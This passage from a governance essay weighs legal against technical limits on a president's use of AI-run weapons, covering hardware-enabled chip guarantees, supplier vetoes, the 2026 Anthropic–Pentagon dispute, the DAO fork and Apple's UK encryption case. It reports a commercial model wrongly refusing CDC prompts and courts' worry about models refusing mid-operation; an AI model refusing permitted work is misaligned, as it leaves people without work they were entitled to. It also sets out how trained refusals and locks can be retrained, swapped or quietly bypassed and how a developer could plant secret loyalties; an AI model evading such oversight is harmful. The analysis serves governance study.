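Giving a court the last word creates a different risk, because a single judge could change the behavior of every government agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest sending these disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Forethought has a similar worry about any committee with the power to interpret an AI system's rules. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature today, the army would probably ignore it, but machines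 trained to defer fully to the court would obey.

The law may also be a poor guide for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legal ideas such as intent don't transfer easily to AI systems, and that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A police officer who recognizes one face at a protest has probably broken no law, but a system that identifies everyone there gives the president a list of her opponents. Participants in the 2025 workshop said that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they approve of.

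Even a well-chosen rule may fail, because users can find ways around a model's training. Someone planning a coup could also split the work into requests that each look innocent. Forethought recommends keeping logs and reviewing them for patterns, but this helps only when the plotter needs many answers from the model, and in a weapon one wrong answer could be enough. Forethought therefore argued in 2025 that armed forces shouldn't deploy AI systems until they were far more robust.

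Unlike the judge's key, a trained refusal doesn't depend on anyone being alive, reachable and brave at the right moment. But if the president's engineers have the model's weights, they can train the refusal away with little compute and without the judge's cooperation, and the judge may never find out.

### Restrictions in the chips

Petrie and colleagues propose a system, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, that could make such retraining much harder. They would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can read the data and instructions going in and out and block any computation that breaks a set of rules. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also disable the chip permanently.

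The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a large group of states. The second processor could also require a regular update, for instance every three months, and stop the chip if none arrived. Whoever signs the updates could then veto further use of the chip by not signing the next one.

One version comes close to self-binding in the strict sense. In what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, a chip's owner accepts rules for a fixed period and can't cancel them, and the chip can prove this to others. A president could commit the government's data centers for a year to running only the model that refuses to plan strikes at home without the judge's approval. Owners could also promise to renew each commitment well before it expired, so a missed renewal would serve as a warning.

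The developer could also use chips to protect a trained refusal, by encrypting the model so that it runs only on particular chips with its safeguards in place. This would keep the president's engineers from simply copying the weights and retraining them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that support only AI agents certified as law-following, much as an iPhone installs only apps that Apple allows. Congress could then require the government to run its agents only on those chips.

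None of this is close to ready. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but wrote that strong physical security and sophisticated methods of verification "could take several years" to develop. They expected early versions to be less secure and limited to simpler rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the devices as conceptual and recommends working in parallel on simpler measures, such as licenses that a chip can check offline.

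Petrie and colleagues list several other limits:

- A chip can't know what people will do with its results. The same computation can find a software flaw for someone who wants to repair it or for someone who wants to exploit it.
- The rules would cover only the most powerful AI systems, since some computing power would always remain outside them.
- A chip inside a drone could prove which limits the drone's software contains, but making sure that nobody swaps the chip during a conflict is "a very difficult problem".
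- States that can make chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing ordinary ones again.

The first two limits are serious for the drone lock. A chip could confirm that the drone is running an approved model, but not whether it is targeting an invader or a protester. A drone that needs only a small model could also run it on a chip the rules don't cover.

Petrie and colleagues also considered permanently restricting what later updates could do. They thought this would be hard to get right, and saw little guarantee that the people who set the rules would bind themselves this way.

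### A model on someone else's servers

A government that rents a model has to send each request to the computers of the company hosting it. Forethought considers that company's terms one of the more durable protections against a coup. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, but a government can't rewrite a company's terms on its own. It wants contracts to let both the government and the company veto especially dangerous uses.

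The company may not know enough to use that power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data, and that much of the work is secret. The host's software can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody at the company can look back over six months of requests and notice a plan. Hosting also suits some military tasks better than others. A drone may lose its connection in combat, so an armed force will probably want its steering software on board. It can more easily use a hosted model to plan missions or sort intelligence.

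A host's veto also gives the host power. Forethought worries that the head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its models, so that weapons using them pass every test and later help him seize power. It therefore recommends that armed forces buy from several suppliers whose systems come from different AI developers. This is a sensible precaution against a disloyal supplier, but it weakens each supplier's veto over the government, because a government with three suppliers can drop the one that refuses. Buying from several suppliers would guard against abuse by either side only if all the suppliers insisted on the same limits.

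### What an owner can order

A state that owns the model, the hardware and the factory can order a version without the veto, wherever the veto is built in. It can rewrite the control software, retrain the model, make chips without it, or move the work to its own servers.

A veto therefore binds a ruler only as far as other people or organizations hold something she needs, such as a model's weights, a supply of chips, a rare engineering skill, or part of a signing key. When a key is split, several holders must each use their part before a machine will accept an update.

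Chips may be the hardest part for most rulers to replace. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI hardware is easy to detect and comes from a concentrated supply chain, so many governments will depend on foreign companies for it. But a president who has stockpiled enough ordinary chips doesn't need the chipmaker's consent this year. Forethought also wants overseers to judge a factory by what it could produce rather than its official purpose, because a plant that makes civilian drones might switch to armed ones quickly and discreetly.

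### Counting people and weeks

Suppose an AI model plans missions for the whole drone fleet and refuses to plan a strike on home soil without the judge's approval. The president wants to replace it with one that doesn't. The figures below are illustrative, and the steps happen one after another.

| Step | The state owns everything | An outside firm hosts the model and agrees | The firm refuses and the state finds a new supplier |
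|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials settle the order | 3 people, 1 week | 3 people, 1 week | 3 people, 1 week |
| Someone supplies a model without the veto | 8 government engineers, 2 weeks | 15 of the firm's staff, 3 weeks | 40 of the new supplier's staff, 16 weeks |
| Testers check that it works with the drones | 6 people, 1 week | 6 people, 1 week | 20 people, 6 weeks |
| Technicians approve and install the changes | 12 people, 1 week | 12 people, 1 week | 12 people, 1 week |
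| Total | 29 people, 5 weeks | 36 people, 6 weeks | 75 people, 24 weeks |
| People outside the president's command | 0 | 15 | 40 |

Under full state ownership, all 29 people work for the president. Any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist, but she can replace them with people who won't. Five weeks is much longer than the afternoon needed to change one setting in the control software, but many crises last more than five weeks.

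Hosting adds only one week of delay if the firm agrees, so almost all of the protection comes from the possibility that it will refuse. If it refuses, the president needs 24 weeks and a second company that will agree. In the removal model, half of all crises ended within two months, so a delay of almost six months would outlast more than half of them.

She could shorten the wait by preparing for it. If the armed forces already used a second supplier's model for other work, the 16 weeks might fall to 4 and the total to 12. If the government had kept a copy of the first firm's weights, the wait would be almost as short as the five weeks needed under full ownership. She could also try to force the firm to cooperate. A 2026 dispute between the American government and the AI company Anthropic tested how well a supplier can keep refusing under government pressure.

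How the firm refuses also matters. If it withdraws the model altogether, the fleet may go 24 weeks without a system to plan its missions, even if another country attacks. An honest president has good reason to avoid depending on such a supplier. If the firm blocks only strikes at home, the drones can still defend the border, and she has less reason to look for a replacement.

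## The Anthropic dispute and United States rules on autonomous weapons

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was close to a test of whether a government will keep a supplier that forbids only a few uses. American defense and intelligence agencies have used the company's Claude models since 2024, and by early 2026 it had agreed to lift most of its restrictions on military use. It kept only its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon still decided to drop it as a supplier.

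### A limit in a contract

Judge Rita Lin set out the evidence in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic supplied a special version of its model, Claude Gov, to the department or its contractors, who ran it on systems the company didn't control. The two restrictions were terms in a usage policy, and after delivery Anthropic couldn't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic never saw the scores, so the company might never have found out if an officer had used Claude to choose drone targets.

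Anthropic also builds limits into the model itself by training Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make nuclear or biological weapons. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that built-in restrictions had stopped work for government users more than once. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

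The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for about two years. During that time, it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret clearance. In fall 2025, while discussing a wider rollout of Claude, the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

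### Who decides which uses to allow

On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth said the department would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of government systems. He also said he might do nearly the opposite and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense. He told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

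Amodei refused on February 26. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to find and attack targets on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI can use information about Americans in ways existing laws were never written to address, so a use could be legal and still undermine democracy. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and the company had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

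The argument about reliability gets weaker as the models improve. The argument about surveillance doesn't, and a more capable model could make it stronger.

The government's main argument was about who controls military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and President Trump said that such decisions belonged to him and the people he appointed. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

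According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked that second incident to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Before the department acted against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use. But officials could reasonably worry about the next operation. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) defends the Pentagon on this ground, citing the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

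The argument about control is a good one, since a president, unlike Amodei, answers to voters, and a company that can forbid two uses could later forbid more. But under an "any lawful use" clause, the executive branch's own lawyers decide what is lawful, at least at first, as they did with the strikes on suspected drug boats. A president would then need only a favorable opinion from those lawyers to start using an AI model in a new way.

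### Two laws and two rulings

On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

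| | Section 3252 of the defense procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information technology product |
| Which court decided | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
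| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |

Lin ruled that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also doubted that officials believed their own explanation. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In court, Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he mentioned only the risk from future versions.

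Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for publicly defending the two restrictions, but it did not protect the restrictions themselves. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, so it can still buy from another company even if Anthropic wins every appeal.

The appeals court read the 2018 act more broadly. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"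 and causing military operations to fail.

That worry applies even without a kill switch. A trained refusal requires no action by Anthropic, so a model could decline a task in the middle of an operation even if the company had no access to it. It is less clear how often this would happen. The department and its contractors test each version before approving it, and the department decides when to install a new one, so it should catch many refusals in advance. But no test covers every situation in a war. At the hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

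The majority's reading could affect any supplier that wants to build a veto into its product. A firm that added the judge's key to a drone without the government's agreement might also be "manipulating" how the drone works, however good its reasons. The president could avoid this problem by ordering the firm to add the key, but then she could also order the firm to remove it.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside words such as "sabotage", covered only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

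On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

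A slow case helps the government because the Pentagon can keep removing Claude while the two sides argue about whether it is allowed to. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The judges thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war.

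### Replacing the supplier

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, or about 26 weeks, to remove Anthropic's products, which is close to the 24 weeks in the made-up example of replacing a firm that refuses. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and the company had already offered to help with a transition, so the department could keep using Claude while it looked for a replacement.

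A Pentagon official has since said that 90% of the department's classified AI work has left Anthropic. The department wanted to show that it could manage without the company, and the figure could refer to users, tasks or programs. The remaining 10% may be the hardest to move. Still, if the figure is roughly right, the Pentagon replaced most of a major supplier's classified work within months. In that case, a supplier's refusal only delays a president unless the other suppliers refuse too.

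Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so a company that wanted the work had to allow any lawful use. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was criticizing a rival that had just won the work his company had lost, so his opinion is not strong evidence about what the layer does. But the Pentagon is unlikely to agree to a safeguard that it expects to seriously restrict what it wants to do.

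The punishment was also a warning to other companies. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers told it they had doubts about working with it. The Pentagon showed that it could make defending a limit very expensive for a supplier. Lin's ruling reduces that cost somewhat by striking down the order against doing any business with Anthropic, an order the government conceded had no legal basis.

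The government remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited in the Northern District of California's order, the National Security Agency was already deploying it. A supplier may have more influence through its next model than through one the customer already has, if the next model is clearly better than rivals' models.

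Suppliers can also drop their own limits. In February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon, Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to pause AI development.

### What the Pentagon requires of itself

If suppliers allow any lawful use, the only remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own rules. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before the military fields them, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

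The directive has never clearly defined what level of human judgment is "appropriate", and the department decides what is enough. A commander exercises judgment by approving a single strike, and arguably also by sending 200 drones into a district with orders to attack anything that looks like a weapon.

The department can also rescind the directive on its own. Under the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, the secretary must notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress may learn of a change only after it takes effect. Everyone who must follow the directive works for the secretary, who can change it, and the secretary works for the president.

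### The Senate committee's text

The National Defense Authorization Act is the law in which Congress sets defense policy each year. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a version for 2027 that would turn much of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what the text would require. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds conditions that engineers and inspectors could check:

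- Operators must be able to supervise the system, and to intervene or stop it.
- A fail-safe must let people take manual control.
- The system must give its controllers enough data to monitor it.
- It must keep records of how it selected targets and why.

The text would also make the existing review process a legal requirement and create a central record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

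The committee's text would forbid the use of AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The text does not forbid the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president with a few minutes to respond could therefore still make the launch decision herself from a list of options that an AI system had drawn up.

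Democrats wrote most of this language, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the language is not hostile to autonomous weapons. The language would not restore either of Anthropic's restrictions. Lethal autonomous weapons would remain legal, and the protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

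The text also gives nobody outside the president's command a veto over force. Her own officers supervise the weapons and can stop them. The nuclear provision keeps a human in the decision, but that person can be the president acting alone. These rules would do more to prevent accidents and keep machines from acting without orders than to restrain a president who gives bad orders. The records of target selection are a partial exception, because investigators could later use them to show what she had ordered.

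The act had apparently not become law by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In September POGO described the act as almost done, but in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include limits on AI. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its bill number, S. 4784. The House and Senate have to agree on one text before it goes to the president, and they could weaken or drop the AI provisions.

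### From directive to statute

The removal model gives a rough idea of how much more a statute would bind the president than the directive does. Suppose rescinding the directive takes an effort of 0.5, because it needs only her signature, and the chance of punishment is 0.2. With a penalty of 10, she keeps the rule as long as removing it would gain her no more than 2.5. To repeal a statute, she has to persuade both chambers of Congress, in public. If that takes an effort of 2 and raises the chance of punishment to 0.5, the threshold rises to 7.

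But she may not need to repeal it. Her lawyers could decide that sending out 200 drones with general orders satisfies the requirement for "appropriate" human judgment, much as earlier lawyers decided that bombing Libya did not amount to "hostilities". If she loses 1 by doing this and has a 0.3 chance of being punished, the threshold is 4. She will take the route with the lowest threshold, so the vague wording means the statute raises the threshold from 2.5 to only 4, instead of the 7 it would reach if she had to repeal it.

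More concrete requirements are harder to reinterpret. An engineer can test whether a weapon has a working manual control. A president who wanted to remove that control would have to break the law openly, break it in secret or ask Congress to change it. Congress passes a new defense act every year, so a friendly majority could repeal the requirement in a few lines of a long bill, but the requirement would stay if either chamber refused.

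A statute would also narrow what suppliers' contracts cover, because they allow any lawful use. If Congress made it illegal to field an autonomous weapon without manual control, the contracts would no longer cover one. A company could refuse to help build it without having negotiated special terms, and an officer who refused to use it could cite an act of Congress. If the rule existed only in the directive, the secretary could rescind it before fielding such a weapon, and neither the company nor the officer could cite it.

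## Whether technical limits last longer than legal ones

The Senate committee's rule on manual control would be both a legal and a technical limit, because Congress would require the control and engineers would build it into the weapon. A president who wanted to remove the limit could target either the statute or the hardware, and it isn't obvious which would last longer.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues that software regulates people much as law does. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, an essay often cited as "Code Is Law", observes that the internet's basic protocols carry data without identifying the sender or the content. This made it hard for any government to control who said what, so the design protected free speech even where the law did not. Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018), in *Now the Code Runs Itself*, quote an earlier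 paper in which Lessig says that law depends mainly on the cooperation of the people who live under it, whereas code "can enforce its control directly".

Lessig considered the belief that code guarantees freedom the most dangerous idea for liberty online, because "the code is not fixed". Companies were already adding ways to identify users and label content, which could make the internet easy to regulate. Since people write the code, he wanted citizens to have a say in what gets written.

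### What a lock can do that a statute can't

Suppose the president orders a drone strike on home soil tonight, although a statute forbids it. Any of four officers can stop the launch, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A working two-key lock stops the strike even if none of the four refuses, as long as nobody can remove the lock before morning. It also avoids the coordination problem in Weingast's model, because no group has to guess whether another will resist.

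If she has six weeks, she can replace the four officers with loyal ones who each have a 5% chance of refusing, and the statute's chance of stopping her falls to 19%. The lock also becomes less reliable. In the earlier example where the state owns everything, 29 people took five weeks to replace the model that guards the second key. If each of them has a 2% chance of telling a journalist, there is a 44% chance that at least one will. If only the eight engineers know what the new version is for, that chance falls to 15%. The lock is therefore much more useful against a sudden decision than against a president who plans ahead and tells few people.

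A technical lock also works before the harm happens, while courts usually act afterwards, when a ruling can't help the people a drone has already killed.

A court or a government lawyer also can't reinterpret a controller that checks for two valid keys, as American lawyers reinterpreted "hostilities" and Japan's cabinet reinterpreted Article 9. But officials can still declare that the law doesn't require the lock, or change the information it relies on. A two-key controller needs a list of valid keys, and software that blocks strikes at home needs a map of the protected area. If the president's staff add a friendly official's key to the list, or redraw the map to leave out a rebellious port, the unchanged software will allow the strike.

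The extent of these advantages depends on who controls the software. *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2024) distinguishes "rule by code" from "rule of code". Under rule by code, an operator such as a social media company writes the rules for everyone else and can change them at will. Under rule of code, the rules apply equally to everybody and no single operator can alter them. A president rules by code if her own engineers maintain the drone lock. The lock binds her officers but not her, just as Hobbes's sovereign is not bound by the laws he makes.

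### How locks wear out

A president usually has to change a constitution in public, but software can be changed without outsiders noticing. In 1999, RealJukebox, a program for playing and copying music, was found to be searching users' hard disks and reporting back to its maker. Lessig used the case to show how hard it is to tell what a program is doing. Citizens would have even less chance of checking the drone software, because they wouldn't have a copy to examine, as users of RealJukebox did. Even a defense secretary apparently didn't know about the eight zeros on the Minuteman panels.

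Citizens may also fail to react to changes they could see. Tech Insider's *The Code Is the Law*, a column from April 1999, recalls that nobody seemed to notice when the Netscape browser introduced cookies, the small files that let websites track visitors, but there was an uproar when Intel announced a chip with a built-in digital identity number. People can overlook public laws too. According to the column, hardly anyone noticed Congress's second attempt to regulate indecency online. An identity number in every computer is easy to explain and to dislike. "The president removed the judge's key" would probably also be easy to explain, but "the president changed the procedure for enrolling keys" would not.

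Maintenance gives the owner's staff regular access to the lock. Someone has to enroll a new key when a judge retires, repair security flaws and replace failed parts, and each job is a chance to weaken the lock under cover of ordinary work. If the staff neglect the lock instead, it may eventually jam and ground the drones, which gives the president a respectable reason to remove it. Elkins argued that a constitution gains strength as people come to know and respect it, but a lock tends to get weaker with age because people find more of its flaws and fewer engineers remember how it works.

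The president can also leave the old locks alone and buy new drones without them. Suppose she has 1,000 locked drones and replaces 200 a year. After two years she has 400 unlocked ones, as many as she wanted over the capital in the earlier example, and an inspector could still truthfully report that nobody had removed a lock.

### Ethereum reverses a theft

In 2016, Ethereum's users had to decide whether to break a rule that many of them had thought unbreakable. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and extend under shared rules. Nobody can erase an entry alone, because the other computers would detect the change and reject it. Ethereum also runs programs called smart contracts, which no single person can stop. One of these, The DAO, was an investment fund that its investors were meant to govern through code alone.

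The fund's code had a mistake. Fortune (2026) compares it to a cash machine that pays out before updating the customer's balance, so a thief can keep withdrawing the same money. The thief took about $60 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, when all ether in existence was worth about $1.5 billion.

Ethereum's co-founder, Buterin (2016), announced the theft on June 17 in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*. He explained that the thief had moved the money into a copy of the fund and couldn't withdraw it for at least about 27 days. The fund's ordinary rules had created this delay, and without it there might have been nothing left to recover. Buterin described a plan to freeze the money without reversing any transaction. He asked miners, who run the computers that add entries to the ledger, to install the new software "if they agree".

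The freeze never took effect. On June 28, *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) warned that the freeze would let an attacker make miners run large amounts of code for free, which could slow the network and crowd out legitimate transactions. The developers had written the emergency fix in under two weeks and introduced a new flaw.

That left a "hard fork", a change to the ledger's rules that takes effect only on computers whose owners adopt it. The new version would move the fund's money, including the stolen part, to a contract that paid refunds. The nonprofit Ethereum Foundation wrote much of the software, but Wilcke (2016) said in *To fork or not to fork* that the decision could not be made by the foundation "or any other single entity". A vote of ether holders would determine the default setting in the foundation's main program. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports a result of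 87% in favour. Votes were weighted by the number of coins held, so large holders had more influence, and the percentage doesn't show how many holders took part.

The fork took effect 33 days after the announcement, on July 20. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that it had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners had joined. This was much more ether than the thief had taken, because it included ether that friendly hackers had removed from the fund to keep it safe.

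A minority rejected the change and kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. According to Fortune (2016), some objected that influential investors in The DAO were lobbying for the fork and would profit from it. By September 2016 the coins on the old ledger were worth $119 million. The thief still had about 5% of them, or roughly $7 million. The old ledger was still running in late 2026.

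No single person could have made this change. Developers had to write it, miners had to run it, and the exchanges and users who gave ether its value had to accept it. But they agreed less freely than the 85% figure suggests. One mining pool's vote was 65% against the fork, but the pool joined anyway because every other large pool was joining and it might have earned nothing on an abandoned ledger. Officers deciding whether to follow a president face a similar problem, as Myerson's model showed.

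Reijers and colleagues compare the episode with an early twentieth-century dispute between the jurists Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt. Kelsen wanted a legal order that left as little as possible to anyone's personal will. Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, replied that rules presuppose normal conditions, and that whoever decides when to suspend them is the real sovereign. Reijers and colleagues don't endorse Schmitt, but they consider his criticism a serious challenge to any system meant to run itself. Ethereum's code contained no procedure for reversing a theft, so people had to decide outside the code whether to reverse one. Another blockchain, Tezos, includes a procedure for changing its rules and even for changing that procedure. Holders can therefore change the rules within the system, but a large enough group of them can also use the procedure to remove any limit.

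Opinion later seemed to turn against such exceptions. About three years after the fork, a poll asked how much ether would have to be stolen to justify doing it again. The Defiant reports that 63% of almost 14,600 respondents said it would never be acceptable. It suggests that people may have changed, or may answer differently when the loss is hypothetical. The second would be time inconsistency, but nobody can tell which is right without another theft of that size.

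Ethereum's rule was harder to break than a lock that one owner controls, but once most of the important participants wanted an exception, they made one in only 33 days. A drone lock would give dissenters less recourse than Ethereum did. Ethereum's minority could keep its own copy of the ledger because a ledger is easy to copy, but if 15% of drone units rejected an update that removed the judge's key, the other 85% could still fire.

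### Apple's locks in America and Britain

Apple designed its phones so that it couldn't read the data on them. After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, investigators found a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, so the FBI could not safely guess. In February 2016 a federal judge ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system without that limit.

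Apple couldn't decrypt the phone, but it could have weakened the lock, because the phone accepted any update with Apple's digital signature. Apple refused, arguing that the government had no power to make it write such software and that the result would endanger every other iPhone. Without Apple's signature, the FBI needed someone who knew of a flaw in the lock. The government dropped its demand in March after an outside party found one, and no higher court decided whether Apple had to comply.

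The later dispute concerned data in Apple's cloud service, iCloud. Apple normally holds the encryption keys to much of this data, so it can hand the data over when the law requires. An optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys on the user's devices so that Apple can't read ten further categories of data, including backups, photos and notes. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. According to news reports, Apple received such a notice covering users worldwide in January 2025.

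*Apple Pulls Encrypted iCloud Security Feature in UK Amid Government Backdoor Demands* (MacRumors, 2025) reported on February 21 that Apple had withdrawn Advanced Data Protection from Britain. A commentator quoted in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026) calls this a third option, besides building a back door or keeping the feature. Apple could still say that it had never built a back door, but new British users lost the protection.

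People who had already switched the feature on still have it. Apple says it can't turn the feature off for them, and that it will give them a period to do so themselves if they want to keep their iCloud accounts. Twenty-one months later, Apple had still set no deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). In *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*, MacAnorak (2026) gives the example of two people with identical iPhones who pay for the same services, but only one of them can have the stronger encryption.

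The lock worked as intended, since even its makers couldn't open it. But a company that can't remove a lock can still stop serving people who keep it and stop offering it to new customers. A president could likewise ground any drone that needed the judge's key and buy new ones that didn't.

American pressure helped for a while. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, apparently limited to British users, and that the United States was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. If the report is correct, the United States had enforced the limit mainly for its own citizens.

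Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, summarised these reports in a judgment of November 19, 2026. Apple's first legal challenge had ended after circumstances changed, and the company brought a second in July (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The government argued that even confirming the notice's existence would harm national security. The tribunal disagreed, saying that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. New British users still can't turn the feature on.

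A government spokesperson defended the notice by saying that decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes the statement in full. The argument closely resembles the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, and it has some force here too, because no British voter had approved a design that put data beyond the reach of a warrant. Apple's encryption was never a promise by the British government, so it is evidence about how a technical limit survives an order to remove it, but not about how a ruler treats a limit she chose.

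In Britain the change required only a government order and one company's compliance. Apple complied while contesting the order in court, and users had no vote. Only Apple can change iCloud, so if it had refused, the government could not have given the work to someone else, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused. Despite this unusually strong position, Apple withdrew the feature within about two months of the reported order.

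### Five measures

Neither kind of limit lasts longer on every measure.

| Measure | Legal limit | Technical limit | Which is usually stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to remove | From one favorable legal opinion to years of amendment procedure | An afternoon for a software setting, about five weeks in the drone example, 33 days for Ethereum | Depends on the design |
| People needed | A few lawyers or judges, or a large majority of legislators | Two engineers, one company, or most of a worldwide network | Depends on the design |
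| Visibility | Usually public, but Britain wouldn't confirm its notice to Apple | Often hidden, unless outsiders can inspect the system | Legal |
| If nobody acts | The text stays in force, but a breach goes ahead | The blocked action stays blocked | Technical |
| Carry-over to new systems | Automatic if the wording is general | Engineers have to build it in again | Legal |

On the first two measures, limits of the same kind differ more from each other than legal limits differ from technical ones. El Salvador's Assembly removed its presidential term limit in one evening, after removing the required delay. Colombia's president never managed to remove his. Changing Ethereum's rule required agreement among thousands of people, while two discreet engineers could have removed the simplest drone lock. Knowing that a limit is technical is therefore little help in predicting how long it will last,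 unless one also knows who can change it.

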